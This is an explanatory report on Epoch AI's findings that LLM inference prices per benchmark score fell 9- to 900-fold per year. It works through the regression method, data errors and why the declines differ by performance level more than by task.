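# How fast LLM inference prices fall, and why unequally: Epoch AI's findings

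## What is being priced: tokens, models and levels of performance

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have become much cheaper to use since 2022 for any given quality of answer. Epoch AI's analysis *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, published on 12 March 2025, found that the price of reaching a given score on a standard test fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50. The analysis covers prices up to February 2025, and Epoch warned that the fastest declines had all come in the preceding year and might not persist.

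Epoch AI is a research nonprofit that collects data on the computing power, cost and capabilities of AI systems. On its mission page, *Making sense of AI*, it describes its approach as "neutral to any specific agenda". Epoch returned to the subject in September 2026 with *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), which measured the decline on five benchmarks and estimated that prices fall by a factor of 13 per year. Figures as far apart as 13 and 900 can both describe falling AI prices, and knowing what vendors charge for helps explain how.

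### Tokens and the bill

Inference means running a trained model to answer a request. A developer pays to train a model before releasing it, but inference costs money every time someone uses the model. Companies sell inference to other businesses through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, and they charge by the token. A token is a unit of text, often part of a word, and 1,000 tokens make roughly 750 English words.

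Vendors list two prices per million tokens. The input price covers everything the customer sends, including instructions, attached documents and earlier conversation. The output price covers what the model generates, and it is usually several times higher because a model can process its input all at once but has to produce its output one token at a time. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, according to *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

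Suppose a customer sends GPT-4 a document of 3,000 tokens and gets back a summary of 1,000. At $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, the document costs 9 cents and the summary 6 cents, for a total of 15 cents.

Two prices per model are awkward to plot on a chart, so analysts often merge them into a blended price. Epoch followed the convention of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and tracks their prices, and gave input three times the weight of output:

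blended price = (3 × input price + output price) / 4

For GPT-4, this gives (3 × $30 + $60) / 4 = $37.50 per million tokens, the figure in Epoch's table. *Prices Tumble*, another DeepLearning.AI article, lists its November 2023 successor, GPT-4 Turbo, at $10 for input and $30 for output, which blends to $15. From GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, the input price fell by a factor of 3, the output price by a factor of 2 and the blended price by a factor of 2.5.

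The summary above has three input tokens for every output token, so the blended price gives its exact cost. Many requests have a different ratio. In October 2025 the programmer Simon Willison (2025) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. The request took 18 input tokens and 1,513 output tokens and cost 0.7583 cents. Haiku's list prices of $1 and $5 blend to $2 per million tokens, and at that rate the drawing would have cost 0.31 cents, about 40% of the actual charge. A blended price is more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a particular customer will pay.

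### Four prices that move differently

"The price of AI" can mean the list price of one named model, the price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, the price of the current best model, or the cost of completing one task.

Developers rarely change the list price of a proprietary model, which is one they keep private and whose sale they control. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and found only one proprietary model whose token price changed. Earlier exceptions include GPT-3, whose price fell from $60 to $20 in September 2022, according to Epoch's table.

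Open-weight models are priced differently. Their developers publish the parameters, the numbers that a model acquires in training, so any company with suitable hardware can host the model and sell access to it. Competition among hosts pushes the price down. In Epoch's table, the price of Llama 2-7B, a small open-weight model from Meta, fell from $0.20 per million tokens in December 2023 to $0.13 in April 2024. Prices can also rise, as Gundlach and colleagues saw when cheap hosts stopped offering older models. Hosts' prices for the same model often differ by a factor of ten at any given time, according to *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Epoch used the developer's own price where there was one and otherwise the median across hosts.

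Epoch's headline finding is based on the price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score. In March 2023, the cheapest model to score 86% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was GPT-4, at $37.50 per million tokens. GPT-4 Turbo brought the price to $15 that November. In May 2024 GPT-4o halved it to $7.50, and within two weeks Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro offered the same score for $2.19. By February 2025 Gemini 2.0 Flash offered it for $0.18. Economists call this a quality-adjusted price, because it tracks the cost of a constant level of quality as products change. Customers benefit from these declines only if they keep switching models.

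Someone who always buys the best model faces a different price again. Epoch's table includes four models, released between March 2023 and June 2024, that set successive records on GPQA Diamond, a science test. In order of release, they cost $37.50, $15, $7.50 and $6 per million tokens. The price per token of the best model therefore fell by a factor of about 6 over those fifteen months, far less than the price of the cheapest model at a fixed score.

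The cost of completing a task depends on the number of tokens used as well as their price. Reasoning models use more tokens because they generate long intermediate work before they answer, which the vendor bills as output. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. In a talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier, lead author of the 2025 analysis, explained that these models do better on many tasks the longer they run, so a buyer can get more accuracy by paying for more tokens. Epoch left reasoning models out of its 2025 analysis because a low price per token would have made them look cheap, even though running a whole test on them was expensive. Gundlach and colleagues, who did count tokens, estimate that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark has been rising by a factor of 3 to 18 per year.

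An invented example shows how far the four can diverge. In January of year 1, the best model is A, which scores 60% on some test, costs $10 per million tokens and uses 2,000 tokens per task. A year later, A still costs $10. A small new model, B, also scores 60% with 2,000 tokens per task and costs $1 per million tokens. The new best model, C, is a reasoning model that scores 85%, costs $8 per million tokens and uses 20,000 tokens per task.

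| Price | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, per million tokens | $10 | $10 | none |
| Cheapest model scoring at least 60%, per million tokens | $10 (A) | $1 (B) | 10 times cheaper |
| Best model, per million tokens | $10 (A) | $8 (C) | 20% cheaper |
| One task on the best model | 2 cents | 16 cents | 8 times dearer |

Customers who are content with 60% can switch to B and pay a tenth of what they paid before, but those who want the best performance pay eight times as much, even though every token costs less.

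### The six benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score models. Epoch's 2025 analysis used six, and on each of them it took the scores of successive record-setting models as its levels of performance:

- MMLU has multiple-choice questions on general knowledge in 57 school, university and professional subjects. Epoch's levels run from 43.9% (GPT-3) to 87% (GPT-4 Turbo).
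- GPQA Diamond has multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at the level of a PhD. The levels run from 33% (GPT-4) to 56% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet).
- MATH-500 consists of 500 problems from mathematics competitions, with levels from 44% to 79%.
- MATH level 5 takes the hardest of five difficulty grades in the larger collection from which MATH-500 also comes. The levels are lower, from 23% to 48%.
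- HumanEval sets short programming exercises and runs automatic tests on the code. Epoch used only two levels, 67% and 71%.
- Chatbot Arena Elo is a rating, not a percentage. People compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one, and the votes feed a rating system like the one in chess. The levels run from 1,106 to 1,285.

Naming a performance level after a famous model can lead readers to overestimate the ability it represents. Epoch's most quoted figure, a price fall of 40 times per year, is for GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond. That level is 33%, on a test where guessing among four options yields 25%. GPT-4's 67% on HumanEval was also easy to beat. Three months later, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 71% at less than a tenth of the price.

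Epoch also cautioned that benchmarks leave out much of what makes a model useful, such as its speed. It added that developers may train on test questions, accidentally or deliberately, and that this seems to have become more common since 2024. If such training raises a cheap model's score, the measured price of that score falls faster than the price of the ability it is supposed to measure.

### Converting between rates

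Studies of AI prices express the same trend in several units. A factor per year, the unit of Epoch's headline, is the number of times cheaper something becomes in twelve months, so a factor of 10 means a fall of 90%. For a factor F, and assuming a steady rate of decline:

percentage fall per quarter = 100 × (1 − F^(−1/4))

halving time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln F

With F = 13, the fourth root is about 1.90, so after one quarter the price is 1/1.90, or 53%, of its starting level, a fall of 47%. Quarterly falls compound, so after four quarters the price is 0.53⁴, or about 8%, of the original, which is one thirteenth. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, compare this decline to a $50,000 car selling for $296 two years later.

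| Factor per year | Fall per year | Fall per quarter | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 89% | 42% | 3.8 months |
| 13 | 92% | 47% | 3.2 months |
| 50 | 98% | 62% | 2.1 months |
| 900 | 99.9% | 82% | 1.2 months |

How unequal the declines look depends on the unit. The two ends of Epoch's range differ a hundredfold as factors per year but only about threefold as halving times, and as annual percentages they look close, at 89% and 99.9%. In orders of magnitude (powers of ten), the range runs from about 0.95 to 2.95 per year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard, lets readers switch between such units for other trends. For example, it gives the growth in computing power for training as 5 times per year, a doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 orders of magnitude per year.

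A total fall in price is easy to confuse with an annual rate. EconoTimes' *Epoch AI Data Show a 99.5% Drop in Prices* (2026), an article of 4 November that reuses the 2025 data, reports that the price at an MMLU score of 86 fell from $37.50 to $0.18. That 99.5% fall took almost 23 months, so the first and last prices imply an annual fall of about 94%, or a factor of about 17 per year.

When a trend lasts less than a year, annualising gives a larger fall than the one observed, because it extends the trend into months that nobody has observed. Epoch's 900-fold figure is for GPT-4o's level of performance on GPQA Diamond and is based on four models released over seven months, from May to December 2024. The listed price fell from $7.50 to $0.12 in that time, a factor of about 62. It would have fallen 900-fold over a full year if the pace had held for another five months.

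Rates from such short periods also depend heavily on the end date. The following figures are calculated from the first and last prices in Epoch's table and are not Epoch's own estimates. The price fell from $7.50 to $0.12 between 13 May and 13 December 2024, which is equivalent to falling nearly 1,200-fold per year. Epoch's data continue to 5 February 2025 and contain no cheaper model at that performance level. Including those eight extra weeks cuts the rate to about 280-fold per year.

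## How Epoch computed the rate of decline

For each rate, Epoch AI took a benchmark score, listed the few successive models that offered at least that score at a new lowest price, and fitted a line to measure how steeply those prices fell. Its table contains 21 such lists, each for a different combination of benchmark and score.

### Prices and scores

Epoch took the prices from its own database and from Artificial Analysis. The 21 lists draw on 36 distinct observations, each a model at a particular price. Nine of these came from Epoch's database because Artificial Analysis had no public prices for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. If a model's price changed after release, Epoch entered the model again with the new price and date, so GPT-3 appears twice, before and after its 2022 price cut.

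Where a vendor charged more for long prompts, Epoch used the price for the shortest prompts. Artificial Analysis has since changed the blend of three parts input to one part output that Epoch borrowed from it. Its *Benchmarking Methodology* now describes a blend of seven parts cached input, two parts other input and one part output. (Cached input is text the vendor has already processed and usually bills at a discount.) Output has gone from a quarter of the blend to a tenth, so adding current blended prices to the end of Epoch's series would give a false trend.

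Epoch excluded reasoning models because price per token is misleading for them. For other models, it checked that the cost of running a whole benchmark had fallen at broadly similar rates to the price per token.

Most of the benchmark scores came from Artificial Analysis too. Epoch ran MATH level 5 itself and used its own evaluations to fill gaps in GPQA Diamond. It filled gaps in the other benchmarks with results from the website Papers with Code or from the models' developers. Epoch had no GPQA Diamond score for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, so it assumed the model would have matched the 33% scored by the June 2023 version, which had performed similarly on many other tests. The starting point of Epoch's most quoted trend depends on that assumption.

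The 21 lists have 119 entries but draw on only 36 observations, so the same models recur often. Phi 4, a small open-weight model from Microsoft, is the last entry in nine of the lists. A mistake in one price or score can therefore affect many of the rates.

### Choosing the levels and the models

Epoch's performance levels are the successive record scores on each benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, they include GPT-4's 33%, GPT-4 Turbo's 50%, GPT-4o's 53% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 56%.

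For each level, Epoch went through the models in order of release date. It kept each model that scored at or above the level and cost less than every earlier model that did.

At GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond, the list starts with GPT-4, at $37.50 per million tokens. GPT-4 Turbo joins it in November 2023 at $15. An updated GPT-4 Turbo from January 2024 also costs $15, so it does not qualify. Mistral Large lowers the price to $6 in February 2024. Of the three Claude 3 models Anthropic released a week later, only Haiku makes the list, at $0.50; Opus cost $30 and Sonnet $6. Llama 3 70B, at $0.89 that April, does not qualify because it costs more than Haiku. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Phi 4 complete the list. At least 30 other entries reached 33% but are left out because they did not set a new lowest price.

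Epoch calculated a rate only for lists with at least four entries. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro set a GPQA Diamond record of 61% in September 2024, but by February 2025 only one cheaper model in the table had matched it, so that level has no rate. The rule prevents Epoch from fitting a line to two or three points. It also biases the results towards fast declines, because a level counts only after at least three successive price cuts, and levels where prices fall slowly are less likely to have had that many.

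### Fitting the line

Epoch fitted a log-linear regression to each list, which means fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the price:

log₁₀(price) = a + b × t

Here t is the time in years since the first model on the list, a is the logarithm of the fitted starting price, and b is the slope. Ordinary least squares chooses the line that makes the squared gaps between the actual and fitted logarithms as small as possible in total. Writing y for the logarithm of the price, and t̄ and ȳ for the averages, the slope is

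b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

and the rate of decline is

factor per year = 10^(−b)

A slope of −1 means prices fall by a factor of 10 per year, and a slope of −2 means a factor of 100.

A line fitted to logarithms describes a price that falls by the same percentage each year. A line fitted to the prices themselves describes one that falls by the same number of dollars. Epoch chose between the two with the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), a score for comparing statistical models:

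BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

In this formula, n is the number of data points, k is the number of quantities the model estimates, and L measures how probable the observed data are under the best-fitting version of the model. A lower score is better. The first term penalises complicated models, which can fit almost anything. Epoch's two candidate models estimate the same number of quantities, so they receive the same penalty, and the one that fits better gets the lower score. Epoch found that the log-linear model scored much lower.

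A straight line fitted to the six prices, in dollars, listed for GPT-4's level of performance on GPQA Diamond would fall by about $23 per year. It would reach zero in July 2024 and put the price of Phi 4 that December at minus $9.

### GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond

The table below shows all six models with Epoch's actual and fitted prices in dollars per million tokens.

| Model | Date | Score | Years (t) | Price | log₁₀(price) | Fitted price |
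|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 33% | 0 | $37.50 | 1.57 | $53.03 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 November 2023 | 50% | 0.65 | $15.00 | 1.18 | $4.68 |
| Mistral Large | 26 February 2024 | 36% | 0.96 | $6.00 | 0.78 | $1.49 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4 March 2024 | 33% | 0.97 | $0.50 | −0.30 | $1.38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10 May 2024 | 39% | 1.16 | $0.13 | −0.89 | $0.70 |
| Phi 4 | 13 December 2024 | 53% | 1.75 | $0.12 | −0.92 | $0.08 |

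The average of t is 0.91 and the average logarithm is 0.24. The numerator of the slope formula is −2.725 and the denominator is 1.673, so the slope b is about −1.628. The price therefore falls each year by a factor of 10 to the power of 1.628, or about 42, which Epoch reports as 40.

The first and last prices alone give a lower rate than the regression does. The price fell from $37.50 to $0.12 in 21 months, a factor of about 310, which is equivalent to a factor of about 27 per year. The regression gives a higher rate because its line starts at $53, above GPT-4's actual price, and ends at $0.08, below Phi 4's.

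The line fits the six prices loosely. Mistral Large cost four times its fitted price, and Gemini 1.5 Flash cost less than a fifth of its fitted price. Most of the decline happened between November 2023 and May 2024, when the lowest price fell from $15 to $0.13. It hardly changed over the next seven months. With so few points, and such scattered ones, the slope is very uncertain. Applying the textbook formula to Epoch's table gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 800 times per year. This interval is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes that the errors are independent, but a price made the list only if it was lower than the one before.

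### Prices with the wrong dates

Some of the prices in Epoch's table are later than the dates beside them. The table gives Gemini 1.5 Flash a price of $0.13 in May 2024, but Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick (2024), in *Gemini 1.5 Flash price drop with tuning rollout complete, and more*, announced that Google would cut the price to that level on 12 August, with input at $0.075 and output at $0.30. The original prices were $0.35 and $1.05, or about $0.53 blended, according to the technology news site Verdict. At that price, Gemini 1.5 Flash would not have made the list, because Claude 3 Haiku was slightly cheaper. Willison (2024), in *Gemini 1.5 Flash price drop*, lists Haiku at $0.25 and $1.25, or $0.50 blended.

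Mistral Large has the same problem. DailyAI's *Mistral AI releases new model and chatbot to take on GPT-4* reported launch prices of $8 for input and $24 for output, which blend to $12, twice the figure in Epoch's table. But GPT-4's starting price is reliable, because OpenAI's documentation page for the model, *GPT-4*, still lists the launch prices.

This is probably because Artificial Analysis publishes current prices. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong that uses the same source, points this out. Epoch's rule of entering each price change separately seems to have missed these cases. Gundlach and colleagues instead used archived snapshots of past prices.

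The errors have little effect on the rate for GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond. Correcting the price of Mistral Large and moving Gemini 1.5 Flash to August leaves the rate at about 42. Reapplying Epoch's selection rule to the corrected data adds two more models from the summer of 2024, Gemma 2 27B and Mistral NeMo, and raises the rate to roughly 50.

Individual price drops can look much more sudden than they were. Epoch's table lists Gemini 1.5 Pro at $2.19 from May 2024, ten days after GPT-4o's release at $7.50. But Google's *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits* (2024) announced cuts of 64% for input and 52% for output from 1 October. If $2.19 is the price after those cuts, the blended price before them was between about $4.60 and $6.10, and the price of matching GPT-4's score on MMLU took months rather than days to fall from $7.50 to $2.19.

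### Does the lowest list price represent the market?

Epoch tried to follow the most cost-effective model at each level, so its results describe what a customer could pay, which can differ greatly from what customers paid on average. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) analysed usage data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service and from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models. They found that open-source models were 90% cheaper than closed ones of the same measured intelligence, and that such price gaps persisted. MIRI noted that list prices also leave out discounts and how much each vendor sells.

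For open-weight models, Epoch used the median price across hosts, not the lowest. MIRI found hosts charging between $0.90 and $9.50 for Llama 3.1 405B, with a median of about $3.50, which Epoch used. With that price, Epoch's data give a decline of about 47 times per year at GPT-4 Turbo's level on GPQA Diamond. With $0.90 instead, and nothing else changed, the decline is about 80 times per year.

One reason to prefer the median is that the cheapest host may be selling at a loss to win customers, or running a modified version of the model that needs less computing power and gives slightly different answers. Another is that MIRI collected its prices in December 2024 or January 2025, so the $0.90 offer may not have existed when the model came out in July.

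### Do equal scores mean equal usefulness?

Epoch accepts that benchmark scores are an imperfect measure of a model's capability, since they leave out qualities such as speed and some models may have trained on the questions. Using six benchmarks makes the results depend less on any one test, but training on test questions could inflate scores on several of them.

The method also doesn't account for performance above the chosen level. Phi 4 scored 53% on GPQA Diamond but counts only as a cheaper way to get GPT-4's 33%. The fall in price therefore understates the gain for customers who value the extra 20 points.

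Scores also vary by chance, because a model can give different answers to the same question, and small differences in prompting or marking affect the total. To measure this variation, Epoch compared 33 GPQA Diamond evaluations that both it and Artificial Analysis had run. The two scores differed by an average of 2.9 percentage points, ignoring direction, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. When positive and negative differences were allowed to cancel out, the average was only 0.1 points, so neither organisation scored models consistently higher.

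Epoch considers this difference normal because its own GPQA Diamond scores have a standard error of about 3 points. Two independent scores with that much error would differ by about 3.4 points on average, slightly more than Epoch observed.

An error of 3 points can still decide whether a model makes the list. Claude 3 Haiku scored exactly 33%, the minimum for GPT-4's level. Had it scored 32%, two models from April 2024 would have taken its place and the rate would have been about 41-fold, almost unchanged. The result for GPT-4o's level is much more sensitive to such errors. Phi 4 tied with GPT-4o at 53%, and its price of $0.12 produces the 900-fold rate at the top of Epoch's range. Had Phi 4 scored one point lower, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash would have replaced it and the rate would have been about 150-fold.

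### Are the cheapest models in the data?

Epoch acknowledges that its dataset may lack some models that were cheaper than the ones it selected. It thinks these are unlikely to change the trends much, because the cheapest models at a given performance level tend to be well known.

A missing model can bias the rate in either direction. The measured decline is too slow if a cheap model is missing from the end of a list, and too fast if one is missing from the beginning, because the price was already lower than it appeared. The early data are sparse, with only two entries at GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond from 2023. If a little-known model had offered the same 33% for $5 in July of that year, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large would not have set new lowest prices, and the rate would have been about 29 instead of 42.

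## How unequal the declines are, and what the inequality consists of

Epoch AI's 21 rates of price decline range from 9 to 900 times per year, with a median of 50. Removing the data from before January 2024 raises the median to 200. The fastest trends all start after that date, which is why Epoch cautioned that they might not persist.

Epoch's title describes the declines as unequal "across tasks", but its text attributes the variation to the level of performance. If the task makes the difference, the price of programming help might fall faster than the price of answers to science questions. If the level does, prices fall faster for newly achieved performance than for older performance, whatever the task. Epoch's table contains enough data to compare the two explanations.

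### Rates by benchmark and level

The table below gives the factor by which prices fell per year for each of the 21 lists. Each row is named after the first model to reach the level, with the score that defines the level in brackets. These rates, and the other calculations in this section not credited to Epoch, were calculated for this report from Epoch's table and can differ slightly from its rounded figures.

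| First model at the level | MMLU | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (Nov 2021) | 12 (43.9%) | – | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 (Nov 2022) | 16 (64.8%) | – | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (Mar or Jun 2023) | 9.4 (68%) | – | 18 (44%) | – | 9.3 (71%) | 9.6 (1,106) |
| GPT-4 (Mar or Jun 2023) | 16 (86%) | 42 (33%) | – | 73 (23%) | 37 (67%) | 76 (1,186) |
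| GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023) | 36 (87%) | 46 (50%) | 172 (74%) | 160 (36%) | – | 246 (1,256) |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | – | 870 (53%) | 715 (79%) | 715 (48%) | – | 178 (1,285) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Jun 2024) | – | 250 (56%) | – | – | – | – |

Rates of price decline differ much more between performance levels (rows) than between benchmarks (columns). On GPQA Diamond, the rate rises about twentyfold from GPT-4's level to GPT-4o's. Across the benchmarks at GPT-4's level, it varies less than fivefold. The rates are more even at GPT-3.5 Turbo's level, where general knowledge, programming and human votes all have rates between 9 and 10, and only MATH-500 falls outside that range.

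The starting model accounts for about 86% of the variance in the logarithm of the rate, and the benchmark accounts for a little under half. These shares overlap because the MMLU lists mostly start with older models and the GPQA Diamond lists with newer ones. Together the two account for about 93%, so the benchmark adds only 7 percentage points to what the starting model explains. The exact shares mean little with so few lists (seven arbitrary groups would account for about 30% by chance), but the gap between the starting model's share and the benchmark's is wide.

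### Comparing tasks over the same period

Some of the difference between tasks comes from when each list ends. Epoch's line for each list stops at the last price cut, so later months without a cut do not count. For GPT-4's level of performance, the last cut came in July 2024 on HumanEval, October 2024 on Chatbot Arena, December 2024 on GPQA Diamond and February 2025 on MMLU.

A fairer comparison takes the first price at each level and the lowest price available by 5 February 2025, when Epoch's data end.

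| Level | First price | Lowest price by Feb 2025 | Total fall | Factor per year to Feb 2025 | Factor per year from fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, MMLU | $37.50 | $0.18 | 208-fold | 17 | 16 |
| GPT-4, GPQA Diamond | $37.50 | $0.12 | 313-fold | 21 | 42 |
| GPT-4, HumanEval | $37.50 | $0.10 | 375-fold | 23 | 37 |
| GPT-4, Chatbot Arena | $37.50 | $0.07 | 536-fold | 27 | 76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GPQA Diamond | $15.00 | $0.12 | 125-fold | 47 | 46 |
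| GPT-4o, GPQA Diamond | $7.50 | $0.12 | 62-fold | 280 | 870 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPQA Diamond | $6.00 | $0.18 | 33-fold | 260 | 250 |

Over the same 23 months, the price of matching the GPT-4 of March 2023 fell by a factor of 17 to 27 per year across all four benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond alone, the factor ranges from 21 to 280 per year, depending on the starting model. The rate therefore varies much more with the starting model (thirteenfold) than with the task (less than twofold) here. Each rate is rough because it is calculated from only two prices.

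On GPQA Diamond, the larger total price falls had the slower annual rates. GPT-4's level became 313 times cheaper and GPT-4o's only 62 times cheaper, but GPT-4o's fell over a much shorter period. This pattern holds throughout Epoch's table because all 21 lists end at nearly the same price, between 7 and 18 cents per million tokens. A list's rate therefore depends mainly on how expensive the first model was and how many months passed before a very cheap one matched it. GPT-3's level on MMLU had the largest total fall, from $60 to 7 cents, but this took almost three years, so the rate was only 12 times per year.

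### Separating the level from the date

Each starting model has both a score and a date, so the comparison above doesn't show whether prices fell faster because the level was higher or because the period was later. Comparing two levels on the same benchmark over the same months can separate these explanations.

Between 13 May 2024 and 5 February 2025, the lowest price for a score of 53% on GPQA Diamond fell from $7.50 to $0.12, a factor of 62. The lowest price for a score of 33% fell from $0.13 to $0.12 in Epoch's table, but the table uses the wrong launch price for Gemini 1.5 Flash. With the correct price, it fell from $0.50 to $0.12, a factor of about 4. Both declines occurred in the same market over the same period, so the difference must come from the performance level.

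Most of the decline at the 33% level came in the year after November 2023, so the measured rate also depends on which months the data cover.

Both comparisons fit a pattern in which the price of reaching a performance level falls fastest when the level is fairly new and only expensive models can reach it. Once a very cheap model reaches it, the price has little room left to fall. In their 2026 data, Roodman and Bye also found that price declines slow as a level ages.

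A high score does not by itself make the price fall quickly. On HumanEval, the price of scoring 67% fell by a factor of 37 per year, while the price of scoring 71% fell by a factor of only 9.3. The two price series are almost the same from June 2023, when a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 71% at $3.25 per million tokens. But the 67% series begins three months earlier, with GPT-4 at $37.50. Without GPT-4, the price of scoring 67% would have fallen by a factor of about 16 per year. The first model to score 71% was already cheap, so the price of that score started lower and fell less.

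The price of that 71% level fell the most slowly in the analysis. It went from $3.25 to $0.12 over 18 months, in five fairly evenly spaced cuts, and the fitted line stays reasonably close to all six prices. This makes the bottom of Epoch's range better supported than the top. Prices for GPT-3.5 Turbo's levels on MMLU and Chatbot Arena also fell at almost the same rate, though many of the same models appear in all three lists.

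### The 900-fold decline

The top of the range, for GPT-4o's level on GPQA Diamond, depends on four models:

| Model | Date | Score | Price per million tokens | Cheaper than the previous model by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 53% | $7.50 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 56% | $6.00 | 1.25 times |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24 September 2024 | 61% | $2.19 | 2.7 times |
| Phi 4 | 13 December 2024 | 53% | $0.12 | 18 times |

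The price fell by a factor of 3.4 in the first four months, and then Phi 4 cut it by a factor of 18. A line through the first three models alone shows a decline of about 31 times per year, so adding Phi 4 multiplies the rate by almost 30. Three models are too few for Epoch to report a rate. Without Phi 4, Epoch's rule would admit two later models, and the rate would be about 150 times per year, as given earlier.

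The next two fastest rates also depend on Phi 4. GPT-4o's levels on MATH-500 and MATH level 5 both have a rate of 715 because the two lists contain the same four models at the same prices: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, an updated Gemini 1.5 Flash and Phi 4. Without Phi 4, each list would have only three entries and no rate, and the fastest rate in the analysis would be about 280, for GPT-4 Turbo's level on MATH-500.

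For a customer who cared only about matching GPT-4o's score on this test, the price fell 62-fold. But the annualised figure of 900 is a poor guide to how much any buyer's costs fell, and it is a poor basis for a forecast because it rests on four data points.

### Did price declines accelerate in 2024?

Epoch took the cheapest models it had already selected, removed those from before January 2024 and fitted new lines. The median rose from 50 to 200, and Epoch concluded that price declines had recently accelerated "across performance levels and benchmarks". This check is useful because it holds the performance levels constant and changes only the period.

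Repeating the exercise with Epoch's table gives a median of about 195, close to its figure. Nineteen lists still have the four entries that Epoch requires. Five of them began after January 2024, so their rates do not change. Of the other 14, ten become faster and four become slower:

| Level | All data | From January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, MMLU | 12 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MATH-500 | 18 | 4 |
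| GPT-3.5 Turbo, HumanEval | 9 | 6 |
| GPT-4, GPQA Diamond | 42 | 25 |
| GPT-4, HumanEval | 37 | 40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, MMLU | 36 | 195 |
| GPT-4, Chatbot Arena | 76 | 760 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GPQA Diamond | 46 | 920 |

The acceleration was strongest at GPT-4 Turbo's levels, while price declines slowed at several older levels, including the one behind Epoch's most quoted figure. Shortening the lists also exaggerates the acceleration. For GPT-4 Turbo's level on Chatbot Arena, the rate rises from 246 in the full data to more than 30,000 in the shortened data, because only four models remain and they span 19 weeks. The price actually fell about 58-fold in those weeks.

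The 19 lists also overlap heavily. Without the 2023 models, nine of the lists start with GPT-4o at $7.50 in May 2024. The median of 200 largely reflects the speed of a single event, in which cheaper models caught up with GPT-4o.

Some of the apparent suddenness comes from the misdated Gemini prices in Epoch's data. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* also shows a break around May 2024, in a chart with the same weakness. The post suggests that cheap open-source models may have forced down the prices of later proprietary models. When it looked only at models with open licences, it found smaller declines that differed less between levels of quality. This fits the idea that competition made the declines at the top unusually steep, but does not prove it.

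Even with corrected dates, prices at GPT-4o's level fell much faster in the second half of 2024 than prices at GPT-4's level did in 2023. In that sense, the decline did accelerate at the higher levels. The data end in February 2025, which is too early to tell whether this was a lasting change in pace or a single round of catching up.

### Small models catching up

The lists end at similar prices because nearly all their final entries are small models, or models that their developers sell as cheap and fast, such as Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. These models improved rapidly. The *AI Index 2025*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, tracked the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU. In 2022 it was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, and by 2024 it was Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, which is 142 times smaller, with 3.8 billion.

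This helps explain why prices fall in steps. A small model costs about the same whether it scores 52% or 53% on GPQA Diamond, but it matches GPT-4o only at 53%. When it reaches that score, the lowest price for GPT-4o's level drops at once from a large model's price to a small one's. At levels that small models had already reached by early 2024, the price could only fall from one cheap model's price to another's, as it did from 13 cents to 7 at GPT-3's level on MMLU.

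Small models catching up would therefore produce both the very fast price declines at GPT-4o's level and the slow ones at GPT-3.5 Turbo's. A general acceleration fits the table less well, because it would have sped up the declines at older levels too.

### Training tuned to benchmarks

Small models might also have caught up with larger ones more on the tests than in general ability. Epoch warned about models being trained on test questions, and this seems to have become more common since 2024, the period in which Epoch found the fastest price declines.

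Phi 4's results give some reason for concern. It matched or beat GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond (53% each), MATH-500 (81% against 79%) and MATH level 5 (65% against 48%). But on Chatbot Arena, Epoch lists it among the models that matched the original GPT-4 and not among those that matched GPT-4 Turbo, so its rating was between 1,186 and 1,256, well below GPT-4o's 1,285. It also scored below GPT-4's 86% on MMLU.

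Phi 4 could show this pattern because it was tuned to the tests, or because it really is strong in mathematics and science but is weaker at conversation and stores less knowledge, which is plausible for a small model. Epoch's data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Either way, Phi 4 was a cheap substitute for GPT-4o on only some kinds of question.

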